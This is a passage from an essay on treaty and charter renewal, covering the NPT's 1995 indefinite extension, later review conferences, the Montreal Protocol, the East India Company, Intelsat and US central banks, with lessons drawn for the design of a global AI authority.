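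The last obstacle was the wording. An early draft had the conference deciding "by consensus" that a majority existed, and some governments refused to be counted in a consensus for permanence. Dhanapala removed those two words. The final text noted that a majority favoured indefinite extension and concluded from this that the treaty would continue indefinitely. Governments that disliked the result could accept this as a statement of fact. Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*, describe the outcome as a consensus that a majority existed.

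Avoiding a vote gave small groups more power than they had under Article X.2, whose majority rule would have let 90 governments ignore the rest. Once the conference president and the leading powers wanted unanimity, any government willing to demand a vote could prevent it. Egypt used this on 9 May, when it and 13 other Arab states introduced a resolution that criticised Israel by name. The United States refused to accept that and tried unsuccessfully to get President Mubarak to overrule his delegation. Eventually the United States, Britain and Russia sponsored a milder resolution that called for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, without mentioning Israel. Onderco and Nuti conclude that Egypt would not have had this bargaining power if the conference had voted.

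On 11 May the members adopted the resolution and three decisions, all without a vote.

### What participants' memories can settle

Parts of this account, especially the private pressure, depend on what diplomats remembered years later. Onderco and Nuti took more care than most interviewers, questioning 28 former officials separately, without showing them one another's answers, and gathering documents from several countries. In March 2018 they brought some of the officials together in Rotterdam, where historians could question them about contradictions. The officials had retired and could talk more freely than in 1995, although the editors removed passages in two places at a participant's request.

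The participants could not agree on who had thought of the principles. Sven Jurschewsky, a Canadian diplomat, said that he and Goosen had first discussed them at a pool table in a manor house near Southampton and had finished a joint draft the day before the conference. Abdul Minty, who had advised Nzo, replied that the diplomats had no authority for such talks and that the idea came from a debate inside South Africa, which he had led. Du Preez said that Minty had argued in Pretoria for a single fixed period and that the idea of principles came from Mbeki. Goosen might have talked to the Canadians and then used the same ideas in Pretoria. In that case each man could be describing the part he saw, but dated drafts would be better evidence than their memories.

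Memory can also fail on simple points. Du Preez places the Bandung meeting months before the conference, but Rauf and Johnson, writing in 1995, date it to the conference's second week. His belief that American pressure did not influence Mbeki is much harder to check than a date. He was at the Pretoria meeting and can report what Mbeki said there, but not everything Mbeki was considering. He also acknowledges that the American letters led to the meeting.

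The most important disagreement is over whether indefinite extension would have won a vote if one had been held. Du Preez doubts it. He says many who signed Canada's list had no instructions from their governments and would probably have voted for a rolling extension, and he cites a survey by two advocacy groups that found only 63 to 73 firm supporters. He also says Canada never made the list public. Rauf and Johnson, however, report that the names were read out in open session on 5 May, that the total had reached 111 by 11 May, and that more than 90 delegations came to each of two meetings for signatories.

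Their evidence suggests that a majority for permanent extension was likely by the last week. But participants at Rotterdam also thought that governments would not have honoured their signatures without something in return. If so, a majority probably supported permanent extension with concessions, but perhaps not without them. The opponents' bargaining power came largely from this need for concessions and from the fear that a narrow defeat would drive some countries out of the treaty.

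### What the deadline won

Before 1995, the treaty guaranteed only one review conference, and a majority of members had to request each later one. The preparatory meetings dealt mainly with procedure. Under the first decision, members would hold a conference every five years, with a preparatory meeting, normally lasting ten days, in each of the three years before it. These meetings would discuss how to carry out the treaty and would make recommendations. Reviews would set aims for the future as well as judge the past.

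The principles in the second decision included a test-ban treaty no later than 1996, early negotiations on a ban on producing weapons material, and "systematic and progressive efforts" by the nuclear powers to reduce their arsenals. Governments finished negotiating a test ban in 1996. The principles gave no date for disarmament itself, which Onderco and Nuti report made them easy for the nuclear powers to accept.

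The third decision, the only legally binding one, made the treaty permanent. The nuclear powers were determined to keep the extension from depending on the other two decisions, and diplomats put the three on separate lines of the final text to avoid suggesting that it did. If a nuclear power later broke its promises, the other members could complain at every review, but they could not take back their consent to permanence.

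The non-nuclear states may have settled for too little. American officials told the Rotterdam meeting that Washington had been ready to consider a binding promise not to use nuclear weapons against treaty members that had none, which non-aligned countries had wanted for decades. The United States never had to offer it. Even if it had, China's reluctance might have prevented all five nuclear powers from agreeing.

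The events of 12 May, the day after the extension, are some of the best evidence of how much the date had mattered. The conference still had to agree on a review of the past five years, including progress on disarmament. According to Rauf and Johnson, Britain and France in particular now saw little reason to compromise. Non-aligned governments, bitter about the pressure they had faced, would not accept weak language. Dhanapala proposed reusing words on disarmament that everyone had approved a day earlier, but both sides refused, and the conference ended without a final declaration.

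Other causes contributed to the failure to agree. The private talks had drawn senior diplomats away from the committee on disarmament, time was short, and some participants at Rotterdam blamed the committee's chairman. Yet the same governments that had agreed on wording while the extension was undecided could not do so once it was settled. That is roughly what one would expect if the bargain had depended on the extension remaining undecided.

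Judged by whether the rules changed, the conference was a partial success for reformers. They gained a better review process and clearer promises, but the main rule change made the treaty permanent, so there would be no later date on which it needed their consent to continue. In Barbara Koremenos's model, states make a fixed-term agreement permanent once they have corrected how it divides the gains. In 1995, many members still disliked the division but made the treaty permanent because they were more afraid of losing it altogether.

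### Permanence or rolling renewal

Supporters of permanence argue that a treaty against nuclear weapons works only if countries trust it to last. A government will hesitate to give up the option of a bomb if its rival may be free to build one in a few years. Dhanapala also came to see permanence as a foundation for disarmament, since the nuclear powers were unlikely to give up their weapons while more countries were acquiring them.

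Du Preez notes that under a 25-year rollover, members would have had to approve the next period at the review conference that met in 2022. That conference ended without agreement, and he suspects that a decision to renew might have been impossible too. But the conference failed because it needed consensus, whereas an extension would have needed only a majority. Many governments that could not agree on a final text might still have voted to keep the treaty. His worry also applies mainly to a rollover in which the treaty lapses unless members renew it. Under Indonesia's proposal, a deadlock in 2022 would have left the treaty in force.

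The opposing view is that non-nuclear countries gave away the only leverage that the nuclear powers could not ignore. Dhanapala and Rydell record that many governments believed the mere possibility of a failed renewal would push the nuclear powers to keep their promises, and Dhanapala admits that he shared this belief. The concessions of early 1995 and the collapse of 12 May support this view.

It is less clear how much leverage a later date would have provided. If a government discounts future losses by 5 per cent a year, losing the treaty in 25 years matters to it about 30 per cent as much as losing it now, and losing it in 15 years about 48 per cent as much. Politicians who expect to leave office within a few years may care even less. This is consistent with the lack of movement on a test ban for most of the treaty's first 25 years. South African officials had considered renewals every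 15 years, which would have brought pressure more often but also given countries more occasions to worry about the treaty ending.

Automatic renewal would have been safer for non-proliferation than a rule requiring approval for each new period, but it would have given members less bargaining power. To carry out a threat to end the treaty, a majority would have had to vote to end their own protection against nuclear-armed neighbours, and the nuclear powers might reasonably have doubted that they would. The approval rule would have made the threat more believable, but only by making an accidental lapse more likely.

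Members could have looked for a penalty that did not put the whole treaty at risk. For example, nuclear powers that missed agreed targets might have lost a specific privilege while the ban on new nuclear states stayed in force. Article X.2, however, let members decide only how long the entire treaty would last. An AI authority's charter could allow members to renew some powers and not others, so that they could realistically carry out a threat to refuse renewal. It could also rule out permanent renewal, so that no single conference could abolish all later renewal dates.

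After 1995, a dissatisfied member could still leave the treaty under the withdrawal clause. Dhanapala's "nightmare" was that countries frustrated over disarmament might come to see withdrawal as their remaining leverage. Withdrawal is a poor substitute for a collective vote, because a country that leaves alone draws suspicion from its neighbours and possibly attention from the Security Council, while the treaty continues and the nuclear powers keep their weapons.

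## Thirty years of review conferences without an expiry date

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty made it permanent in 1995. Two of the four review conferences they held before that year ended in agreement, as did two of the six they have held since. These figures don't support much of a conclusion about what the treaty lost along with its end date.

### Why before and after is a weak comparison

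Chance could easily have produced this record, which comes from a single treaty that changed once. If the four agreements had fallen at random among the ten conferences, at least two would have come in the first four conferences about 55 per cent of the time.

The Cold War ended at about the same time as the treaty became permanent, which makes the effects of permanence hard to isolate. The world's stock of nuclear weapons fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000 today, and a crude comparison would credit permanence with much of that fall. Growth in membership would bias a comparison of the reviews against permanence, because the treaty had 91 members in 1975 and has 191 now, so twice as many governments can object to a text.

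Only one of the early conferences, in 1990, met near the deadline, and it failed. The later conferences are better evidence of how reviews work when the treaty's survival doesn't depend on them.

### What the conferences produced

At every conference from 1975 to 1990, countries without nuclear weapons complained that the nuclear powers were not disarming, as Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995* records. In 1975 the members agreed on a declaration that welcomed the first American-Soviet arms agreements and regretted that the arms race had continued. In 1980 they could not agree on the wording of a declaration. In 1985 non-aligned governments drafted two resolutions, one for a halt to nuclear tests and one for a freeze on arsenals. Putting them to a vote would have ruled out a consensus declaration, so these governments settled for having the drafts printed after the declaration.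 The 1990 conference failed because members disagreed about a test ban.

| Conference | Final document agreed | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Yes | Slow progress on disarmament |
| 1980 | No | Slow progress on disarmament |
| 1985 | Yes | A ban on nuclear tests |
| 1990 | No | A ban on nuclear tests |
| 2000 | Yes | How firmly to promise disarmament |
| 2005 | No | Whether the promises of 2000 still counted |
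| 2010 | Yes | A conference on weapons in the Middle East |
| 2015 | No | The same conference, which had not met |
| 2022 | No | Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant |
| 2026 | No | Whether to name Iran |

None of the ten conferences changed the treaty's text or anyone's powers under it. At most they produced promises, the strongest of them in 2000, when the nuclear powers gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals and the members agreed on thirteen practical steps. These included bringing the test ban into force and preserving a treaty that limited missile defences. The United States left that treaty in 2002, and the test ban is still not in force. At the 2005 conference, Egypt and others insisted on keeping the promises of 2000, which the American government would not reaffirm. Members spent more than two of the four weeks arguing about the agenda and other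 procedure.

In 2010, members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty approved a 64-point action plan and called for a conference in 2012 on a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which never took place. In 2015, the United States, Britain and Canada rejected a plan to have the UN Secretary-General convene it by a set date, and the review failed. As had happened before, members fell out over ambitious promises they had made at the previous review conference.

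The 2022 conference met a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia rejected any reference to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, and the conference ended without agreement on substance. The members did agree to set up a working group on improving the review process, according to official texts in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

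### The 2026 conference

The eleventh conference met in New York for four weeks in April and May 2026. New START had lapsed in February, and the United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran at the end of the month. On the first day, the American delegation objected at length to Iran's nomination as one of 35 vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial post.

The conference president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated a first draft early to leave more time for bargaining, then revised it four times. It shrank from thirteen pages to eight, according to Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), he weakened or removed passages that called disarmament urgent, criticised the growth and modernisation of arsenals, mentioned a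 successor to New START, and referred to human control over nuclear weapons. The final draft also omitted the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not mean keeping the weapons indefinitely, although many governments had accepted the indefinite extension in 1995 on that understanding.

In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, Kimball (2026) blames the five nuclear powers for the loss of the disarmament commitments. They disagreed on almost everything else but worked together to remove anything that would have obliged them to negotiate. Viet also dropped paragraphs on North Korea's weapons and the Zaporizhzhia plant, apparently because Russia objected. These cuts upset Japan, South Korea and several European governments. The majority did prevail on one point, keeping the draft's support for the test-ban treaty after the United States tried to remove it.

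On the last day one paragraph was still in brackets because members had not agreed on it. It ended with the words "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran refused to accept it, and objected that Viet had removed an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear sites.

Viet could still have put the draft to the conference. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, explains that this would have forced either Iran or the United States, depending on the wording, to object in public and take the blame. Viet decided against it, saying he wanted to stay neutral. The American delegate said that his government had been ready to accept the final draft and that Iran had held the other members "hostage". Viet said that no state had blocked consensus, because he had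 seen that there was no consensus. Elbahtimy thinks other disputes could also have stopped the draft, which had lost so much that even the treaty's traditional supporters no longer cared much about it.

The members could not agree to improve the reviews either. Earlier drafts would have required the nuclear powers to present reports on their own conduct and discuss them with other members in every review cycle. The last draft would have required this only in the next cycle, and in a "private plenary". When the draft failed, the United States proposed adopting the section on reviews as a separate decision. Japan supported the idea, but Russia and China opposed it. A proposal by the Netherlands and several other countries to hold the next conference a year early, in 2030, also failed, so it will meet in 2031.

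It was the first time three conferences in a row had failed. Viet called the third failure "disastrous", and the American delegate suggested that the reviews might no longer be relevant.

### Why failure costs so little

The treaty did not change when the conference failed. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, told reporters that the members' legal commitments remained in place. The nuclear powers kept their weapons and their special status, and the other members were still barred from having nuclear weapons. For a government content with this arrangement, a failed review is hardly worse than a bland final document, and it may be better than a document with firm promises.

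The conference rules allow a two-thirds vote once efforts to reach consensus have failed, but members have always wanted consensus for a final document. A nuclear power that lost a vote could ignore the result. The conference also can't rewrite the treaty. An amendment needs a majority of all members, including every recognised nuclear power and every member that sits on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. It then binds only the governments that ratify it.

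Consensus is hard to reach even when nearly every state is willing. Diplomats from 130 states took part in 2026. If each state had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, independently of the others, all 130 would accept it only 27 per cent of the time. Governments do influence one another, and a president can win over objectors by cutting the passages they oppose. But as Viet found, each cut also gives the other members less reason to want the document.

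The consensus rule also benefits states without nuclear weapons. Iran could block a text just as the United States could, and the promises of 2000 and 2010 still stand partly because no later conference has agreed to replace them. But members that want change gain very little by refusing a weak text. Non-aligned governments refused one in 1980 and again in 1990, and the nuclear powers did not change their policies in response.

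Elbahtimy argues that a treaty's strength comes from its political authority and its members' continued support, and that repeated failures reduce both. He therefore disagrees with those who say the treaty can function well without agreed documents. If he is right, the failures hurt the nuclear powers, which want other countries to keep refusing nuclear weapons. But the loss is gradual, and all five share it no matter who caused the failure, so no delegation has much reason to give way in the last week of a conference. A gradual loss of support would matter for a global AI authority only if it still needed its members' willing cooperation.

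### Where the pressure for change went

Governments that had lost patience with the reviews pressed their demands in other forums. The 2010 conference had expressed concern in its final document about the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons, and Norway, Mexico and Austria held three conferences on the subject in 2013 and 2014. In 2016 the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, voted to start negotiations on a ban. The next year 122 governments approved the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in January 2021. No nuclear-armed country has joined the treaty, which bans its members from developing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons.

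The nuclear ban treaty's first review conference closed in New York on 4 December 2026. Members adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that the declaration rejects nuclear deterrence as a "fallacy". Members also agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear weapons use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. Parke's *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026), written for the campaign group ICAN, counts 101 countries that have signed or joined.

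Both nuclear treaties held a review in New York in 2026 and sought consensus, but only the ban treaty's members reached it. The most likely reason is that the governments most opposed to the ban had never joined the treaty. Its members could agree on stricter rules for themselves, but no nuclear power had to give up anything.

After the 2015 review conference failed, Arab governments also went to the General Assembly, which voted in 2018 to have the UN convene the Middle East conference. That conference has met since 2019 without Israel or the United States. Governments could take these routes because nobody could stop them from using another forum. A global AI authority with a monopoly might be able to prevent its members from setting up a rival body, which would leave the official review as their only way to press for change.

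### The UN review conference that never met

The founders of the United Nations also promised a review. At San Francisco in 1945, smaller countries objected strongly to giving the Security Council's five permanent members a veto, but they accepted the Charter partly because it offered a chance to reconsider. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Momentum Finally to Change the UN Charter* (2026) quotes John Foster Dulles, an American delegate, admitting that the Charter could not have won acceptance without that chance. A speaker in the Fiker Institute's *Reforming the UN Charter* (2026) says 17 countries accepted it only on this condition.

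The promise became Article 109, which provides for a general conference to review the Charter, in which each member has one vote. Two thirds of the General Assembly and any nine of the Council's fifteen members can together call one at any time. If no conference had met before the Assembly's tenth annual session, in 1955, a proposal to call one would go on that session's agenda. It would then need only a simple majority of the Assembly and the votes of any seven Council members, out of eleven at the time. The Charter therefore required the Assembly to consider holding a conference by 1955, but did not require it to hold one.

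According to Bellion-Jourdan (2026), in *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review*, the Assembly decided in November 1955 that a conference should meet "at an appropriate time" and appointed a committee to consider when that would be. The Council agreed the following month, with the Soviet Union voting against. The Assembly then repeatedly accepted the committee's advice that the time was not right, until the committee stopped meeting in the late 1960s. Members could keep postponing the conference without consequences, so they never had to reject it.

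The idea of a conference to review the UN Charter has recently become popular again. The leaders of Brazil, India and South Africa called for one in November 2024 (Ryan, *Reviewing the UN Charter*, 2026). A campaign called the Article 109 Coalition began in September 2025 (Global Challenges Foundation, *Article 109 Coalition Launches at UNGA*), and Kazakhstan and The Gambia endorsed a review that month. The Club de Madrid, a forum of more than 100 former heads of state and government, added its support in June 2026 (Article 109 Coalition, *Former world leaders call for invoking Article 109 in Madrid*, 2026). The Global Governance Forum's *Article 109, for a renewed UN Charter* sets out a timetable in which the General Assembly calls a conference in 2027 and preparations run from 2028 to 2030.

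Calling a conference to review the UN Charter requires the votes of two thirds of the members, now 129 of 193, and nine votes in the Security Council. Foreign Policy In Focus counts 148 countries that called for UN reform in September 2025, though many of them might not vote for a review conference. The Council's ten elected members could supply all nine of its votes, so the permanent members can't veto the call. They could still block the results, because a change to the Charter needs ratification by two thirds of all members, including all five permanent ones.

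Ryan accepts that the prospects for amendment are bleak but thinks a conference would put the permanent members under public pressure to respond. There is some precedent for this. In 1963 the Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from eleven members to fifteen. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and the United States and Britain abstained, but all four had ratified the change by 1965. A large majority can therefore sometimes persuade the permanent members, at least when the change leaves their vetoes intact. But the Assembly enlarged the Council through the Charter's ordinary amendment procedure, without a review conference.

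### A treaty whose members can tighten it by vote

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has no end date either, yet its members have tightened it many times. At least every four years they must assess its controls, using reports from expert panels on the science, environmental effects, available technology and economics. They can then adjust the limits for any chemical the treaty already covers.

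If members can't reach consensus on an adjustment, a two-thirds majority can adopt it, as long as most of the developing and most of the developed countries voting are in favour. The new limits normally take effect six months after official notice. They bind every member, including any that voted against them, and need no ratification.

Members tightened the controls in this way six times, in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999 and 2007. The original treaty required developed countries to halve their production and use of CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. The 1990 adjustment required them to stop almost completely by 2000, and the 1992 adjustment moved that date to 1996. In 2007 members brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs, which had replaced many CFCs, by about ten years. The scientific panel completed ten full assessments between 1989 and 2022, and members tightened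 the controls within two years of five of them. By the later assessments there was much less left to ban, and an adjustment in 2018 mainly allowed a few small uses of HCFCs to continue.

Members adopted all of these adjustments by consensus, but the possibility of a vote probably helped. A government that refuses to agree knows the others can go ahead without it, so it has more to gain by bargaining for a delay or an exception.

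The voting rule was only one reason for the treaty's success. Chemical companies found substitutes, and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came to support a phase-out. From 1990 a fund paid developing countries' extra costs. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. Powerful governments didn't much mind giving up CFCs once substitutes were available. The nuclear powers, by contrast, are determined to keep their weapons and would hardly have joined a treaty whose other members could vote to make them disarm.

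Adjustments can't add chemicals to the treaty or change its voting rules. Those changes need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In 1990, the year of the first scheduled assessment, members approved an amendment that gave developing countries more power. Under the original rule, a majority for an adjustment had to represent at least half of the members' total consumption of the chemicals, which favoured rich countries. The amendment instead required separate majorities of developing and developed countries. China and India were still outside the treaty, and their growing production could have cancelled out the other countries' cuts, so the rich members had good reason to offer them better terms.

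### When a review without an end date brings change

| Review | Does it have to meet? | Can it bind a member that objects? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | By custom, every five years | No | No change to the treaty since 1995 |
| Nuclear ban treaty | Yes | No | Agreement, with the nuclear powers outside |
| UN Charter, Article 109 | Only if members vote for it | Yes, except a permanent member of the Council | It has never met |
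| Montreal Protocol | Yes, at least every four years | Yes, on limits for listed chemicals | Six rounds of tighter controls |

A fixed schedule on its own seems to achieve little, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members meet regularly and still can't change its rules. In the four cases here, reviews changed the rules for powerful members when the others could outvote them, or when the powerful members wanted something that other countries could refuse. Both conditions held for the Montreal Protocol in 1990. When neither holds, a review will probably produce a statement that every member can accept, or no statement. Four cases can't establish a general law, and the Montreal Protocol had the easiest problem to solve.

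Founders of a global AI authority could copy the ozone treaty for technical limits, such as how much computing power a developer may use without permission. An independent panel would report on a fixed schedule, and a qualified majority could then change the limits for everyone. This would help the authority keep up with the technology, but it would do less to correct faults in the authority itself, particularly if the authority chose the panel or the panel relied on the authority's data.

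Giving a review the power to bind objectors also creates a danger. If the authority's allies held enough votes, they could use each review to extend its reach without the consent of the countries that lost. The charter could guard against this by requiring more votes to expand a power than to reduce it. By Dziuda and Loeper's reasoning, though, members might then hesitate to take away a power that they would struggle to restore, so the safeguard could end up protecting the authority's existing powers.

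## Charters and agreements that had to be renewed or renegotiated

A review conference can adjourn without a decision and leave an institution unchanged. But when an institution's authority expires on a set date, its leaders have to persuade somebody to extend it, so the renewing body can ask for something in return. How much that body gets depends on its independence from the institution, meaning whether the institution can choose its members, buy their votes or intimidate them.

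### The East India Company

Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. By the late eighteenth century the Company ruled much of India, collected taxes there and had its own army, which grew to around 200,000 men. Its exclusive rights had always been temporary, but for a long time ministers used the renewals mainly to raise money. In the 1740s the Company lent the government £1 million at low interest in return for an extension into the 1780s.

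From 1793 the renewals came every 20 years, and Parliament took something away each time.

| Renewal | What Parliament took away | What the Company kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1793 | Some of its cargo space, at least 3,000 tons a year, for private traders | Its trading monopoly and its rule in India |
| 1813 | The monopoly of trade with India, except in tea, and the final say over whether missionaries could enter | Its rule in India and its monopoly of tea and the China trade |
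| 1833 | The remaining monopolies and the right to trade at all | Its rule in India, as trustee for the Crown |
| 1853 | The directors' power to choose civil servants, a third of the seats on the board, and the fixed term | The daily government of India, until Parliament decided otherwise |

Parliament could remove the East India Company's powers one at a time because they were separable. Without its monopoly, the Company could still have traded as one firm among many. Ministers had no other plan for governing India, so they renewed the Company's political powers while cutting its commercial ones. In 1995, the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members could not renew some of its provisions and drop others in this way.

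Ministers opened talks with the Company's directors in 1808, five years before the 1813 renewal, and a committee of the House of Commons spent the next four years investigating the Company. Merchants in Liverpool, Glasgow and other ports wanted to trade with India, especially since Napoleon had closed much of Europe to British goods, and they organised more than a hundred petitions. The Company was short of money and had asked the government for loans, so it was in a poor position to keep them out. It kept the China trade partly because ministers did not want to risk the large share of government revenue that came from taxes on tea.

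Campaigners who lost at one renewal could try again at the next. In 1793 William Wilberforce tried to add a clause to send missionaries and teachers to India, but the East India Company's directors had it removed. In 1813 he and his allies came back with several hundred petitions and won.

In 1833 Parliament had the East India Company's shareholders give up its trade in return for a guaranteed dividend of 10.5 per cent on £6 million of stock, or £630,000 a year, for forty years. Indian taxpayers funded the dividend but had no say in the arrangement. The payment must have made it easier for the Company to accept the loss of its business.

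Parliament was only partly independent of the Company. Several dozen MPs held its stock or had made money working for it. But the directors could not choose who sat in Parliament, and their commercial rivals also had supporters there. Parliament was also protected by geography, because the Company's army was on the other side of the world, while its directors, shareholders and warehouses were in London, within easy reach of the government. If a global AI authority provided security for the governments that voted on its renewal, those governments would not have this kind of protection.

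The renewal dates explain only part of the Company's decline. Parliament first regulated the Company's government of India in 1773, after the Company had nearly gone bankrupt. In 1784 it set up a Board of Control that let ministers overrule the directors on political matters. It ended Company rule in 1858, after a great rebellion in India. None of these changes came in a renewal year. The largest changes in political control therefore followed crises and scandals, while the renewals mostly took away commercial privileges.

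The Company might have lost those privileges anyway, since British industry was growing and free trade was winning supporters. The renewal dates probably had more influence on when it lost them than on whether it did. Many politicians regarded a charter as a contract that Parliament should not break before it expired, so a fixed term protected the Company until the next renewal, when its privileges were open to challenge again. After 1813, opponents of the China monopoly had to wait another 20 years.

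Indians used the renewal schedule too. As the renewal approached, associations formed in Calcutta, Bombay and Madras in 1851 and 1852 and petitioned Parliament for a share in their own government, but they got very little. Parliament was independent enough to take powers from the Company, but it answered to British voters and mostly acted when British merchants, missionaries or job-seekers stood to gain. The members of an AI authority could be just as independent of the authority and still neglect people who had no vote.

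### Intelsat's promise to renegotiate

The United States could have built a worldwide satellite network without Intelsat. COMSAT, which Congress had created for the purpose in 1962, raised $200 million by selling shares and ordered its first satellite before the 1964 agreement. Forethought recounts that European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. They instead negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get.

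American officials wanted partners mainly for political reasons. They hoped a shared network would win over developing countries during the Cold War, and a system imposed by Washington would have undermined that aim. They also needed other governments to allow ground stations on their territory and to agree on radio frequencies, which an international body allocated by vote, with one vote per country.

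The interim agreement based votes on each member's expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. Long-distance calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico counted towards the American total. This formula gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes at first, and a cap on new members' votes kept the American share from falling below 50.5 per cent.

The other members had some protection because fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5 percentage points on top of the American vote, which meant winning over at least one European government. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days on matters such as budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

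| | Interim terms, from 1964 | Permanent terms, from 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of the votes | 60.1 per cent, never below 50.5 | At most 40 per cent |
| All other members' share | At most 49.5 per cent | At least 60 per cent |
| Manager of the system | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition lasting until 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Members could not set them up | Members could, through a set procedure |
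| Assembly with one vote per country | No | Yes |

American negotiators accepted a future renegotiation because they were in a hurry. The Soviet Union was ahead in the space race, and the United States could finish a satellite network first. Telephone companies planned to lay many more transatlantic cables by 1966, which could have made satellites less profitable. AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the United States, also wanted to build its own satellite system. Officials feared that AT&T's system would serve only rich countries, where most of the traffic was. Governments were able to sign within two years of the 1962 law because they promised to settle the hardest questions later.

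The US government also cared most about the early decisions. AT&T favoured satellites at medium altitude, which move across the sky and need expensive ground stations to track them. The government preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the equator and can work with simpler stations. With a majority of the votes and COMSAT as manager, the United States got the design it wanted, and the network reached every continent in 1969. Later votes could change who ran the system, but members were unlikely to replace working satellites.

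A similar bargain over AI would be riskier for the weaker members. If decisions made in the first few years determined what an authority's systems would obey, a fair vote in year nine might come too late to change them.

Intelsat's interim agreement required the United States to call a conference on permanent terms. Its governing committee set out the options in December 1968, and delegations met in Washington the following February. They had so many competing proposals that a smaller committee spent much of 1969 narrowing them down. Japan and Australia offered a compromise in early 1970, a working group turned it into a draft, and a final conference agreed on the text in May 1971. The permanent agreement took effect in February 1973, after two thirds of the members had signed.

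The governments that belonged to Intelsat controlled the renewal, and COMSAT, which had the most to lose, could not stop them from taking over its job. At the last conference, a two-thirds majority could amend the parts still in dispute, so the American majority on Intelsat's governing committee did not decide the outcome.

The United States could have dragged out the talks, because the interim terms stayed in force until members replaced them, and the permanent terms did take effect about three years after the target date. Washington most likely gave way because it had always expected to. Everyone involved in 1964 thought the American technical lead would shrink, so American negotiators had tried to make the interim period as long as possible. France and West Germany began developing their own communications satellite in 1967. By 1969 the United States also had the global network it had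 wanted, and refusing to share control would have damaged the goodwill that the project was meant to create.

The concession was also smaller than it looks. Under the permanent rules, the governing board normally needed two thirds of the weighted votes for an important decision, so a member with 40 per cent could block one unless nearly all the other governors supported the decision. Because votes were weighted by use, the American share would have declined anyway as other countries' traffic grew, and it later fell far below the cap. The United States would probably have struggled to justify its majority for much longer.

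Forethought recommends Intelsat as a model for an international AI project, but accepts that the United States might be less willing to give up later control in this way if its lead were growing.

### American central banks

Congress let the charters of the first two US central banks expire. The First Bank of the United States received a 20-year charter in 1791. When it sought renewal in 1811, the House shelved the bill by 65 votes to 64. The Senate tied at 17 votes each, and Vice President George Clinton broke the tie against the bank. Some opponents thought the bank was unconstitutional, some disliked its foreign shareholders, and others had ties to competing state banks. The country went to war with Britain the next year without a central bank and had great trouble paying for the war.

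In 1816 Congress chartered a second bank, also for 20 years, and President James Madison signed the law. He had opposed the first bank as unconstitutional, but now argued that long public acceptance had settled the question. He had used the same reasoning against Thomas Jefferson in 1790, when he preferred to infer consent from silence.

The Second Bank's president, Nicholas Biddle, applied for renewal in 1832, four years early, because he thought President Andrew Jackson would not dare to veto it before an election. Jackson vetoed it, won the election easily, and then moved the government's money to state banks. Biddle responded by cutting lending, partly to show how much the country needed his bank, but the hardship that followed turned more people against it. The charter lapsed in 1836.

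Congress and the president were independent of both banks. Biddle had lent money to politicians and newspaper editors, but he could not buy enough support to override a veto. These lapses show that an expiry date can end a powerful institution even when its leaders want to keep it. They also bear out Madison's 1790 warning about deadlock. After 1836 the United States had no central bank for 77 years and went through repeated banking panics. Historians still disagree about how many of these panics a central bank would have prevented.

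When Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913, it again set a 20-year limit, this time on the charters of the system's twelve regional banks. The banks opened in 1914, so their charters would have run out in 1934. But in February 1927, during an economic boom, Congress made the charters permanent as part of a broader banking law. Supporters wanted to avoid another fight like the one in 1832. The crash that began the Great Depression came two years later. Under the original term, Congress would have had to decide on renewal just after thousands of banks had failed. It did reform the Federal Reserve in 1933 and 1935 without a deadline, which suggests that the crisis was enough to make it act. Giving up a renewal deadline in good times would matter much more for an institution that could resist ordinary legislation.

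### The Enabling Act

In March 1933 the German parliament, the Reichstag, passed the Enabling Act, which let Adolf Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, even laws that departed from the constitution. The vote was 444 to 94, with Nazi stormtroopers in and around the building and the Communist deputies in prison, in hiding or abroad. The act was due to expire on 1 April 1937, or sooner if another government replaced the existing one. By July 1933 the Nazis had made themselves the only legal party, and from November the Reichstag contained only deputies they had approved. The Reichstag extended the act in January 1937 and again in January 1939. When the second extension ran out in May 1943, Hitler renewed the powers by decree.

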